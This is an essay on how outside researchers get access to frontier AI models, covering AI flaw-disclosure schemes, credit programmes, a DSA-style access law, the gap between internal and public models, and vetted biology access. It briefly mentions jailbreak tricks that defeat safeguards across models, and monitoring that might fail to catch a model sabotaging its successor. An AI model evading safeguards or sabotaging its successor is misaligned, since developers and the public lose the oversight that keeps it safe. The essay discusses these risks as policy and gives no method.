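A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too, but a researcher who discovers one has no obvious way to warn all the companies affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others, proposed adapting the system that software companies use for security bugs.

Researchers would fill in a standard report describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and which systems it might affect. Each company would run a programme that accepted reports of any serious flaw, since most existing programmes covered only conventional security problems such as stolen accounts. A coordination centre would then pass each report to the other developers and users who needed it.

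This would work less well for AI than for software. A software company can usually fix a bug within 90 days, but an AI developer may only be able to make a model's failure rarer. Attackers can use the working prompt if the researcher publishes it when the period ends, but the company has little reason to hurry if researchers never publish. Researchers could instead publish the type of flaw and how often it occurs, and give the exact prompt only to people who can reproduce the result.

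### Company programmes and a legal right

Several developers offer selected researchers free or cheaper use of their models. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI gave successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits and reviewed applications every three months. Anthropic also gave out credits, mainly for work on safety and alignment. These programmes help a student run a small experiment, but they do not let outsiders work on the scale of a company's own staff. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes company figures showing that, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. At that rate, a $1,000 grant would last less than two days, and a 220-day working year would cost over $130,000.

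The company also chooses which researchers get into these programmes. Longpre and colleagues heard that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help, and that some applicants never got an answer.

The EU has tried another approach with social media. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest online platforms and search engines. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. It can object on grounds of security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the request.

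A similar law for AI could let a regulator order a developer to keep an old version running, provide output probabilities or allow enough queries for a proper experiment. Companies would have reason to take it seriously, because in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The problem with such a law would be delay. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until October 2025. Even if an AI researcher waited only a few months for permission to study a model, the company could replace it in that time, so the law would need to make the company preserve the version as soon as someone applied.

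### The models that only staff can use

Scientists who want to use AI have a different complaint, that the best models are not for sale. Anthropic rates its models on an index called AECI, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR published some of these scores in November 2026 in its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An unreleased "Model 4", which Anthropic trained in September and October, scored 178.6, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, which went on sale in September, scored 174.5.

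In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when the June US restrictions took Fable 5 off the market.

The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve and how long a company keeps one to itself. Both are easier to grasp than a point on the index, which has no everyday meaning.

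gap = rate of improvement × delay before release

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a three-month delay in access puts outsiders as far behind as a six-month delay did before.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, also expects the delay to grow. To release a model, a company has to build filters and interfaces, consult lawyers and train the model for tasks such as designing slides, none of which helps to build the next model. The more a company gains from using a model in its own research, the less it will want to spend that effort on customers.

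Staff have other advantages too. Gioino reported that companies have often run models internally without the safeguards they put on their products. Staff can also use far more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put it at roughly 10,000 times as much but gave no calculation. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex product, wrote that having Astra before its release had let the company bring some plans forward by six months.

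The gap also distorts what outsiders believe about AI. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models rule that out. Even METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research much. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

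### Who can still do leading research?

The clearest evidence so far comes from mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with an unreleased version of Claude, and Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. An equally talented university mathematician could not have used either model.

In July, Alpöge had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, treats this as a sign that leading mathematics is moving to people inside AI companies. The counterexample is weaker evidence than the Riemann proof because Alpöge used Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released, so someone outside the company might have found it with enough computing power and the right idea.

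Mathematicians confirmed the counterexample within a day, since anyone with algebra software could check it. In many other sciences, outsiders can't check a result this easily. If a company reports that its unreleased model predicts drug side effects better than existing methods, a pharmacologist can test individual predictions in a laboratory but can't measure how often the model is wrong without a large sample of its answers.

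Private laboratories have led research before, and Hammersley mentions Bell Labs and DeepMind's protein-folding system, AlphaFold. But DeepMind later published AlphaFold's code and predictions, and biologists around the world used them. If companies keep a general research tool to themselves, they choose which problems to use it for. Anthropic, for example, has started a programme to find drugs for neglected diseases. That is a good choice, but specialists in those diseases might have picked different targets.

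The gap matters less for much everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's products successful. A scientist who needs to clean data or write analysis software can use one of these models and keep a permanent copy, so they won't lose access if it is withdrawn. Scientists without access to the most advanced models are at the greatest disadvantage on problems that only the best model can solve.

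### Should companies have to release what they use?

Brinton wants to bar companies from using unreleased models for their own AI research. Patel proposes a version in which companies could not use a model to help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. He was amending a proposal by Dario Amodei that included a waiting period but did not require public release.

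He argues that if a company can't trust its monitoring to catch a customer misusing a model, it can't trust that monitoring to catch the model sabotaging its successor either. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

But releasing a model adds a danger that internal use mostly lacks, because some members of the public, unlike most company engineers, will try thousands of prompts to make a pathogen. A model could therefore be acceptable for supervised research but unsafe to sell. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards before release, and would let them make the released model refuse to do advanced AI research so that rival countries could not use it to catch up. That restriction would be hard on academics who study AI safety, because much of their work is training and modifying models.

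Mills reports that some people in the industry propose instead to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer their abilities through products for science, mathematics and business. Scientists would get some of the benefit sooner than if they waited for a safe general release, but they would depend on a company deciding that their field was worth a product.

### Restricted subjects and vetted access

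Companies restrict some subjects even in the models they sell, and in biology they have good reason. In its assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could help people make known biological or chemical weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors". A university laboratory has many of the same resources, including equipment, trained staff and a legitimate reason to order supplies. The scientists who would benefit most from an unrestricted model are therefore among those best able to misuse it.

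In cybersecurity, refusing researchers access can cause harm, because defenders are racing attackers to find the same flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. If other models had stayed on that trend, a security researcher outside the group selected for access would have waited about seven months for an equally good tool.

AI researchers also face restrictions for commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic have long forbidden customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. An academic who trains a small model on those answers to learn how easily a thief could copy the original may be breaking that rule.

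Vetted access is the usual compromise. A company checks an applicant's identity, employer and purpose, then relaxes particular safeguards for that account and records how it is used. In February 2026, OpenAI began letting security workers verify their identity to get fewer refusals on defensive tasks. But the more people a company admits, the more accounts there are to steal. Suppose a scheme has 5,000 members and each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that none is stolen is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so at least one theft is almost certain. Careful vetting would not reduce this risk, but security keys and limits on what each account can do would.

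### What public computing can provide

Governments can reduce the cost of research by paying for computers, which doesn't require the companies' permission. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Academics can apply through it for time on government and commercial machines, and some AI developers contribute credits for their own models. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips.

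On such a machine, a university group can run a large open-weight model, alter it and examine its internal activity, and no company can close the group's account. Public computing therefore suits safety researchers especially well, provided that open models are similar enough to closed ones for the findings to apply to both. It does not help researchers who need a closed model, because the developer still decides who can use it. The governments at New Delhi wanted AI resources to be affordable for every country, but cheap computing power would not have given scientists access to Mythos 5.

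### A virologist in Nairobi

Suppose a virologist at a public university in Nairobi is working on a human vaccine for Rift Valley fever, a disease that mosquitoes spread among livestock and people in East Africa. She has several candidates and wants to know which mutations would let the virus escape each one. An open-weight model has given her poor answers and the best commercial model refuses to answer, so she applies for vetted access.

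The case for giving her access is strong. She knows the local strains and would notice errors that a company's staff might miss. Few drug companies will invest in a disease that mainly affects poorer countries, so her project may not happen anywhere else. If she and a second group can both use the model, each can check the other's results. If only American and European laboratories qualify, scientists in the countries with the most outbreaks will depend on foreigners to choose their research.

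The difficulty is that someone could use a list of mutations that defeat a vaccine to defeat it deliberately. A reviewer can resolve only some of the doubts about her application.

| Question | What a reviewer can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is she who she claims to be? | Identity documents, her employer, her publications | Whether someone else later uses her account |
| Is the project real? | Funding, and approval from the university's biosafety committee | Whether she will ask about other things once admitted |
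| Does she need this model? | Her results with open models | Whether the restricted model would do better |
| Can her laboratory keep the answers secure? | Its computers, access rules and past incidents | Whether a colleague copies or leaks them |
| Does she intend harm? | Criminal records and references | Her intentions, now and in later years |

The risk in the last row is realistic. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. Ivins had a security clearance and had spent years on legitimate anthrax research, so he would have passed almost any check an AI company could devise.

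For the most dangerous questions, an access scheme has to control the model's answers as well as who can use it. The company could lift only the filter that blocks a researcher's vaccine work, restore it when the project ends, and have a specialist review unusual requests. It could also run the model's analysis of the mutations on its own servers and give her only a ranking of her vaccine candidates. That might be enough for her to choose one, and it would reveal much less to a thief. But neither she nor a second laboratory could check the model's reasoning, and she couldn't explain the ranking to the regulator who has to approve the vaccine.

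Vetting would also not protect her from political decisions. A new American order excluding foreign nationals, like the one in June, would shut her out even if she had done well in the review. A security researcher in Nairobi would have the same problem, and attacks would continue while the order was in force.

The company is also badly placed to make the decision. It would take the blame if she misused the model, while most of the benefit of a vaccine would go to people who are not its customers, so it has more reason to refuse her than society does. An independent panel of biologists and security specialists could weigh both sides and give credit for checks Kenyan authorities had already made on her laboratory. To avoid refusing too often as well, the panel would need funding from somebody other than the companies and legal protection for honest mistakes. It should also have to give reasons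 and hear appeals. Without reasons, the virologist couldn't tell whether the panel had doubted her laboratory's security, which she might be able to fix, or had decided that nobody should get an answer to her question.
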